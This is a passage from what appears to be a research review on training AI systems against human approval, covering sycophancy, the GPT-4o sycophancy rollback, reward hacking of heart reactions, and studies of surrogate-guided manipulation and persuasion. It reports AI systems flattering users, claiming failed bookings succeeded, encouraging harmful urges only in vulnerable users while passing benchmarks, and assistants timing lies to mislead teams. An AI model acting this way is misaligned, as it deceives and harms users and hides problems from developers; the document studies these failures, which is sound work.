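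None of this measures the approval of real people. A language model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading statements, and the satisfaction-trained chatbots came from the experiment with simulated customers. Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people only to check o3-mini's labels. These people's verdicts agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on the kind of statement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. O3-mini matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. Another 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning first and mostly agreed with it, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them.

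The participants saw only the conversation, without the facts the chatbot had left out, and agreed little on which replies were misleading. Raters giving human feedback in that position would have trouble penalizing paltering consistently, even if they were trying to.

The shopping experiments also suggest that a policy with the relevant facts may still need a rater who can verify its answers. In the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, giving the policy the full story helped it become more accurate. But the shopping chatbot usually had the relevant facts from the start, and training still made it less truthful, because an honest reply often disappointed a customer who could not check it.

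The remedy in the earlier shopping paper gives the judge some of that information. The chatbot's reply leads to a simulated purchase, and the customer learns how it turned out before giving a rating. Under this training, satisfaction and the purchase score rose together. Liang and colleagues also tested the method in an online study. People made better purchases and were more satisfied with chatbots trained this way than with chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

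## Whether training on user approval exploits users

The simulated shoppers stood in for users, whose approval may be easier to exploit than that of paid raters. Users supply far more signals, have no instructions or answer key, and tend to reward whatever pleases them at the moment. They also judge answers to their own questions, so a user who asks about a quarrel they had has a stake in who was right, unlike a rater who reads about it.

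### Training on heart reactions

Meta has tested this on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to its replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta's chatbot has so many users that the team could collect 100,000 replies with hearts, which they combined with 900,000 without. They trained a reward model on these to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its scores predicted real behavior well, with a correlation of 0.95 between the scores and the change in hearts from users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

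The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
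| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real approval rose as the helpfulness score fell. But that score is only a proxy for quality, because it comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. Putting more weight on one goal also leaves less for the others, so helpfulness might have fallen somewhat even if hearts were a perfect measure of quality.

The policy's early goodbyes are clearer evidence of exploitation. People often give a heart to close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy learned to end conversations early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a causal Goodhart failure, since a goodbye often accompanies satisfaction but doesn't produce it. Hearts rose overall, but that doesn't show whether users liked the early goodbyes, which may have raised only the reward model's score.

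Replies became more cheerful, and users seemed to like the new tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them when an honest answer would not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

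The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

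Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about the model's behavior:

- **Offline tests**, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking with each new model, were less positive. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

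OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they relied on similar information: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users overrate agreeable answers, the same error raises both the training reward and the test result. The testers could compare the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The testers' doubts were vague but did not depend on how much users enjoyed the answers.

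The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This quick reversal somewhat supports the view that fresh feedback keeps exploitation small. But OpenAI says only that it monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback," so it is unclear whether the ratings fell or people complained in other ways. If complaints revealed the problem, subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

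OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That change should help with flattery that people tire of or regret, but not with flattery they continue to enjoy.

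### How people rate flattery and what it does to them

Controlled experiments can test whether people prefer flattering systems and whether the flattery affects their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models side with the user. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

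In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One chatbot took the person's side and the other did not. People whose chatbot took their side felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgment were larger: people whose reply took their side felt 62% more strongly that they were in the right in one experiment and 43% more strongly in the other.

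In one of those experiments, some participants learned that the reply came from an AI, while others were led to believe that a person had written it. Those who knew it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery affected their judgment just as much.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) told the less agreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The 9% difference in ratings is therefore between approval and condemnation, and the difference between flattery and balanced advice could be smaller. No one established who was right in the real conflicts, so the live experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgments but not that it made them less accurate.

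In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared more degrees of flattery. They used instructions to make one objective and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and also tested the model without special instructions. About 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In a separate benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The table gives each version's accuracy after those challenges and how much higher people rated it than the objective version on five-point scales.

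| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | baseline | baseline |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Those who think people are too unlike reward models expect the gap to open and then stop growing, and these results seem to fit that pattern. Optimizing for these ratings would favor the ordinary version over the objective one, but would give little reason to choose the sycophantic versions over the ordinary one.

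The ratings would not protect much against sycophancy either. A policy that became strongly sycophantic for some other reason would keep its high ratings, even though it gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

The comparison is limited because accuracy and approval came from different tasks, and the instructions changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to agree. People may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the fact that it did. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good with all four versions of the chatbot.

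Flattery can do measurable harm when a task has a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Both a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary GPT model made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. With the ordinary model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small effect. The chatbots did this through the examples they chose. If every example fits a person's guess, the person sees no false statement and no evidence that the guess is wrong.

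*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave beginners technical problems to solve with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the two about equally on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, which suggests that most did not notice the effects of sycophancy. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's misunderstanding of a problem, the participant ignored the correction and rated the chatbot unreliable for contradicting them. Training a chatbot on that rating would make it less likely to correct other users.

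### How training turns a slight preference into a strong one

Training can greatly amplify even a slight preference for agreement in the ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for questions in which the user expresses a false belief and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it.

1. People compare agreeing answers with correcting ones. The bias that matters is the average log-odds of choosing agreement. This can differ from simply counting which kind of answer wins more often, because a few overwhelming defeats can outweigh many narrow wins.
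2. If that average is positive, a reward model that fits people's choices well gives agreeing answers a higher average score.
3. Training shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. For an answer with reward r, ideal training multiplies its original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here β measures optimization pressure, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger β.

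Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let A be the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and C the average among correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(A − C) / [pA + (1 − p)C]

Agreement therefore increases exactly when A is larger than C. Under light optimization, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy optimization, the highest scores count most, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even when correcting answers score higher on average. If the starting policy never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and there are no agreeing answers to amplify.

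For example, suppose that the policy initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that people choose the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed comparisons. A reward model that matches these choices scores agreeing answers 0.5 higher, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. If answers otherwise have equal rewards, ideal training has this effect:

| Optimization pressure β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
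|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. A policy that imitated their choices would agree 62% of the time, but one that maximizes the reward agrees almost always.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection produced sycophantic answers more often as n increased. On questions where the correcting answers scored higher, sycophancy became less common as n increased.

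Optimizing against a reward model can therefore make a policy more honest or less honest, depending on the question. The model was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before. These reward models learned mainly from existing preference datasets, not from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, so the 30 to 40% figure may not apply to user ratings.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. That person may hold the false belief and prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may know it is false. They have not tested this, but if they are right, there is reason to expect more sycophancy from training on users than from training on paid raters.

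They also derive the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents an increase in sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user's belief is false:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(A/C)}

In the example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. The correction prevents amplification but does not remove the original sycophancy. It also requires a way to recognize false beliefs and a reliable detector of agreement. A policy could learn to evade the detector by endorsing a false belief indirectly, such as through selective framing. Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy under best-of-n with a similar penalty, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in a full training run.

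### Policies that exploit only vulnerable users

Average ratings can also hide the fact that a policy flatters only the people most susceptible to flattery. A policy usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can exploit only the errors they share. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation, which can allow a policy to single out the susceptible ones.

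Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy might do with that information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played all of the users and supplied their ratings, and the researchers designed some of these simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiments show what a policy can learn if such people exist, but they don't measure how common such people are.

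The main policy was Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked with users and then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers created four settings:

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking travel or tickets | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
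| Advice on a harmful choice | The user's enjoyment after making the choice | To leave out the dangers and encourage the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Every round used fresh ratings of the latest policy, but those ratings rewarded the behavior, so it grew more extreme. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic.

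In a follow-up experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. The policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from details in their backgrounds, even when the backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% offered little protection. Suppose a harmful answer raises a vulnerable user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Giving harmful answers to everyone would lower the average rating by 2.9 points, so training would discourage it. Giving them only to the vulnerable 2% would raise the average by 0.04 points, so training would favor it, but a developer watching the average would barely notice. Other users' ratings therefore protect vulnerable users only if the policy cannot identify who is vulnerable.

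Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the problem. The harmful policies often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing conventional safety data into training, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve benchmark scores, which could make a harmful policy look safe. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

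Real conversations suggest that some people reward answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The usual cause was sycophantic validation, such as confirming that a person was the target of a conspiracy.

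In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, because the risks were much more common in conversations about relationships than in software work, and people may rate the two differently. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But the finding does not depend on simulated people or on instructions to flatter.

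Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying the words did not sound like their own. A rating collected after they sent the message might have recorded that regret. Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held those beliefs, so later ratings would probably not have revealed the mistake.

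## How much search a human mind can be subjected to

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers by knockout takes 59,999 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. At three minutes per comparison, one person would need about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, for a single question. Thirty thousand people working in parallel could finish the 16 rounds in under an hour, but the total labor would be the same, and each person would judge only a tiny part of the search. A choice between two answers also gives the optimizer at most one bit of information, and less when raters are inconsistent, so even more comparisons are needed.

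With a reward model, people would only have to label pairs once. At the same pace, labeling 100,000 pairs, the number in Gao and colleagues' experiments, would take them about 5,000 hours. The reward model could then score 60,000 answers to every question the developer has, without anyone reading them.

But those extra queries add no information about people. The labels contain at most 100,000 bits about the raters' judgment, and the reward model has to extrapolate the rest. How much search a person can be subjected to therefore depends on whether outputs that score well with a surrogate also work on people.

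A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect surrogate could add to the search. Suppose surrogate scores and human ratings of the same answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Of n answers, the one the surrogate scores highest has an average human rating ρ·m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 60,000, m(n) is about 4.27. If ρ = 0.5, people would on average rate that answer as highly as the best of about 38 answers they had compared themselves. If ρ = 0.75, it would match the best of nearly 900.

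This calculation assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring answers as among ordinary ones. Overoptimization occurs when that assumption fails, so only experiments on people can show how far a surrogate's advantage extends.

### Adversaries trained on models of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether an adversary trained on a model of people can then steer real ones. They considered it infeasible to train the adversary directly on people, who respond too slowly to supply the many samples training needs. They collected choices from people doing a simple task and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict each next choice. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. Then they let the adversary control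 the task for new participants.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy face when a choice earned a reward. The adversary was trained to make people prefer one of the squares. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could control when. The researchers trained it with 18 combinations of settings, for up to 900,000 steps each.

The network had learned from 484 people. The adversary got 157 new people to choose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. It achieved 76.4% against the network itself. It rewarded the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

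The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about people's responses. Even so, people made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

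The third was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person could send money to the adversary. The amount tripled on the way, and the adversary decided how much to return. When the researchers rewarded it for its own earnings, it returned a lot at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. When they rewarded it for equal earnings, it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the person's.

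The surrogate used to train an adversary had to resemble the adversary's target. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. It achieved 73.4% against Q-learning but only 58.1% against the network that imitated people, while the adversary designed to steer people achieved 55.2% against Q-learning.

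Even a surrogate network that fits people well can mislead the adversary, because the adversary may push it during training into situations that never arose in the human data, where its predictions are poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small to limit this problem. They also suggested testing each result on people, retraining the network on those people's responses and repeating the process. This cycle of fresh feedback, which developers can also use to correct a reward model, makes the surrogate more accurate whether the aim is to help people or to exploit them.

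The 2026 paper *Attractor Inversion* analyzes the squares and key-press tasks with an even smaller network of four units. It concludes that the adversaries' rewards change the preference that a person's choices drift toward, rather than steering people one choice at a time. It also proposes a way to audit reward schedules for this effect.

### Misleading advice

The choices in those tasks were simple, and people had no facts to weigh. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on people who could reason and consult one another. Twenty-five three-student teams each answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In every round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The team then earned the points it had assigned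 to correct answers.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered 75% of questions correctly. In the other 15, it timed its lies to lower the team's score. When it lied, it supported the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong this time. It decided when to lie using one of two models of how a team's trust changes. With 12 teams it used a cognitive model from psychology, which calculates trust from counts of right and wrong answers, and with the other 13 it used a neural network fitted to data from human teams.

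The assistant with the neural network significantly lowered scores (p < 0.01), while the one with the cognitive model did not (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05). The neural network had predicted teams' behavior more accurately, so this fits the idea that a better surrogate makes a more effective attack. Part of the drop in scores may reflect only that the assistant gave more wrong answers, because the comparison was with rounds in which it was usually right. Teams came to distrust the assistant, but only after they had lost points because of it.

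A surrogate of human decisions may need little data. For *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task. The four tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in a text, and detecting toxic language in a text. An AI gave a recommendation and an explanation, which showed how much each feature of the case had supposedly counted toward the recommendation.

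Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65 to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Unlike a person, the network provided gradients, so they could adjust an explanation step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They left the recommendation unchanged.

They first used this method to bias people against groups such as women in the income task and Black defendants in the reoffending task. New participants who saw the manipulated explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. Yet they rated the explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as other participants rated genuine ones, so a developer relying on those ratings would not have noticed the manipulation.

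The same method could also help people. When Li and Yin used it to encourage decisions that were likely to be correct, participants became more accurate in three tasks. In the fourth, they were already right more than 80% of the time, which left less room for improvement. A surrogate of human responses therefore makes people easier to influence, but the optimizer's objective determines whether their decisions get better or worse.

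### Images altered to fool vision models

All of those surrogates learned from people doing the task in question. Vision researchers have tested a less direct surrogate, networks trained to classify photographs. The adversarial examples that fool these networks are often ordinary photographs with changes so small that people would dismiss them as noise.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one that was not used to design it, and the researchers hoped this would extend to people. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each.

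In one test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an airplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the image toward "dog." They chose the intended answer significantly more often than chance. When the correct answer was available, the altered images caused more errors than images with the same alteration applied upside down, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. But typical altered images did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

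*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. On average, they picked the version the networks favored roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

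In the strictest test, the researchers altered two versions of an image toward different wrong answers, such as "cat" and "truck." When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to create the images did so 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

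Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, questioned earlier claims that people see what networks see in such images. They argued that the agreement was weak and depended on the images and the answers on offer. One picture, which a network confidently classified as a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. People might choose "volcano" because nothing else on the list looks similar, so they offered it alongside "lighter," "missile" and "table lamp." The 2023 experiments avoid part of this problem, because people chose differently between the same two images when the question changed.

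With image alterations, much less of the effect carried over from networks to people than in the task with two squares. Measured from a baseline of 50%, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had an effect of 26.4 percentage points on its surrogate and 20 on people, about three quarters as much. For the smallest image alterations, the effect was 35.3 points on a network and 2 on people, about 6% as much. This is probably because the surrogate had learned how people respond in the two-squares task, while the vision networks had learned only to label photographs.

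Like the first surrogate, a reward model learns from people's choices, but it has to predict their responses to any text a policy might write, a far larger range than two squares. Text could also have a larger effect than the small one found for images, because the researchers deliberately kept their alterations small, whereas a policy can change every word of an answer.

### Training models to persuade

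The largest experiment with a surrogate for human responses to text concerned political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports studies of 19 language models and 707 issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. A control group gave ratings without such a conversation.

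The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. In later studies, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this reward model chose which one to send.

Choosing each reply as the best of 12 candidates applies at most about 1.6 nats of optimization. An average conversation had about seven replies, for a total of up to 11 nats, slightly more than choosing the best of 60,000 single answers. The person read only the seven replies the reward model chose, so a surrogate reward model can apply a great deal of selection in a nine-minute conversation. However, choosing each reply separately is not the same as searching over whole conversations.

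The selection made open models 2.32 points more persuasive to people. With it, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect. For models that companies had already trained extensively, selection added only 0.63 points on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of the models' factual claims. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table shows how three changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

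| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Optimizing for opinion change therefore came with lower accuracy. But false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Persuasive chatbots made more factual claims of every kind, and those that made the most tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

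A newer chatbot largely avoided this loss of accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of its claims were above the accuracy threshold, though it made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier study. The paper examined only one model, so it does not contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that persuasion and accuracy need not conflict once models have more knowledge. The person being persuaded still may not be able to tell whether they are talking to an accurate model.

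### Whether the gains level off

If human judgment has a limit that optimization cannot push past, persuasion should eventually stop increasing. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such leveling off as models grew. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.59 points, so equal gains required ever larger increases in compute. A flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Earlier research on single political messages, also led by Hackenburg, had found diminishing returns to model size.

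These results show how persuasion changes with the size of the persuading model, but not how it changes as someone optimizes harder against people's responses. To study the effect of optimization, the researchers could only compare chatbots with and without reward-model selection, mostly at a single number of candidate replies per study. Gao and colleagues tracked the gold score from a few candidates to thousands, but the researchers did not do this for persuasion, so their comparisons could not have revealed a peak or a plateau.

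People who talked with the most advanced models had not reached a limit and could still be persuaded further, even though selection helped those models much less than it helped open ones. Newer training made GPT-4o 3.50 points more persuasive, and across the studies, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The method is a more likely explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that advanced models produce more similar replies, which gives the reward model less variety to select from. In that case, the formula for best-of-n overstates the amount of selection, as it does for a model with only two possible outputs. All the candidates at each turn also followed the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect selecting across strategies to work better. The reward model may also have been poor at distinguishing good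 replies that differed only slightly.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by increasing the number of candidates and measuring the effect on new people. If predicted persuasion kept rising but actual persuasion leveled off, they could retrain the reward model on the latest conversations and repeat the test. If actual persuasion then rose again, the reward model had been the limit. If it stayed flat even with varied candidates and an accurate reward model, people were more likely the limit.

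An experiment in which preference training added little persuasive effect does not settle the question either. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 people to read texts on ten political issues, from one of four models or a neutral source. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conspiracy articles, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03 more.

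Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite: imitation had no effect and a learned preference model helped. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. For example, one used fixed texts and the other used conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose their training settings for coherent output rather than persuasiveness. GPT-4's texts changed people's views no more than neutral text did, so the small effect of preference training is little evidence that readers had reached a limit on how far they could be persuaded.

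If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded in writing, the human experts tested so far have not reached it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI was more persuasive than expert humans who had prepared and had incentives to succeed. This weakens the suggestion that evolution has made people such good persuaders that AI can't be much more persuasive. The paper notes that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the experts it tested. It also found that the effects of both AI and human persuasion decayed substantially within months.

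Future optimizers will have more detailed simulations of people to train against. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a policy against a simulated listener and rewards it at every turn for the change in the listener's beliefs, which are read directly from the simulator's output probabilities. No one can read a person's beliefs this way. Rewards at every turn give the policy much more information than a single rating at the end, but the policy may learn to change the simulator's beliefs in ways that would not work on people.

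Checking such a simulator against ordinary human conversations can miss this problem. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with 84 human cases. It includes conversations in which people could earn up to $5 by changing a partner's mind. A simulator that matched those cases perfectly might still be wrong about arguments that no human persuader would think of, and a strong optimizer is likely to search among such arguments.

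### From narrow choices to considered judgment

The experiments show that optimizing against a surrogate can produce small but reliable changes in what people do. The changes affected which square people chose, when they pressed a key, which picture they picked and how they decided a case with AI advice. In most of these tasks people had little reason to reflect, and in some they had no relevant evidence to consider.

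Political opinions come closer to considered judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis predicted which conditions would be most persuasive, and conversations under those conditions moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points out of 100, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. These are large effects for a single conversation. But in a separate follow-up of people who had talked with GPT-4o, only 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. The researchers also doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a paid study.

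None of these experiments showed that an optimizer could make people accept whatever conclusion it chose after they had taken time to check the evidence, but the range of tests is too narrow to rule it out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion has focused mainly on public policy and on people in the US and UK.

But exploiting a rater does not require that degree of control. A rater who compares two answers in three minutes is making a narrow choice, and training can amplify a slight bias in such choices. Suppose an irrelevant feature changes one choice in fifty, so that people choose the answer with the feature 52% of the time instead of 50%, the same effect as in the image experiment. If the answers otherwise have equal rewards, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training at an optimization pressure of 10 would raise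 the share of the policy's answers with the feature from 30% to 49%.

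## Whether noise in human ratings protects or conceals

A bias that changes one choice in fifty is small compared with the ordinary noise in human ratings. Two people often disagree about the same pair of answers, and one person may judge the pair differently on another day. This noise could protect raters by making it harder for an optimizer to learn which tricks work on them. It could also hide exploitation from the developer, who has to detect a rise in errors from the same noisy ratings. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of error and on how the developer uses the ratings.

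### Three kinds of rating error

Independent noise does not depend on the output being rated, as when raters press the wrong key or lose concentration equally often on every output. Item-dependent error is larger or more frequent for some outputs than for others, as when raters make more mistakes on a long proof than on a short joke. Shared error goes in the same direction for many raters, as when most of them believe a false claim stated confidently.

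Suppose that each rater picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time. The consequences depend on where those mistakes fall:

| Where raters make mistakes | Agreement between two raters | Pairs a very large majority vote gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every pair | 68% | 0% |
| 60% of the time on a fifth of pairs, 10% on the rest | 76% | 20% |
| Always on a fifth of pairs, never on the rest | 100% | 20% |

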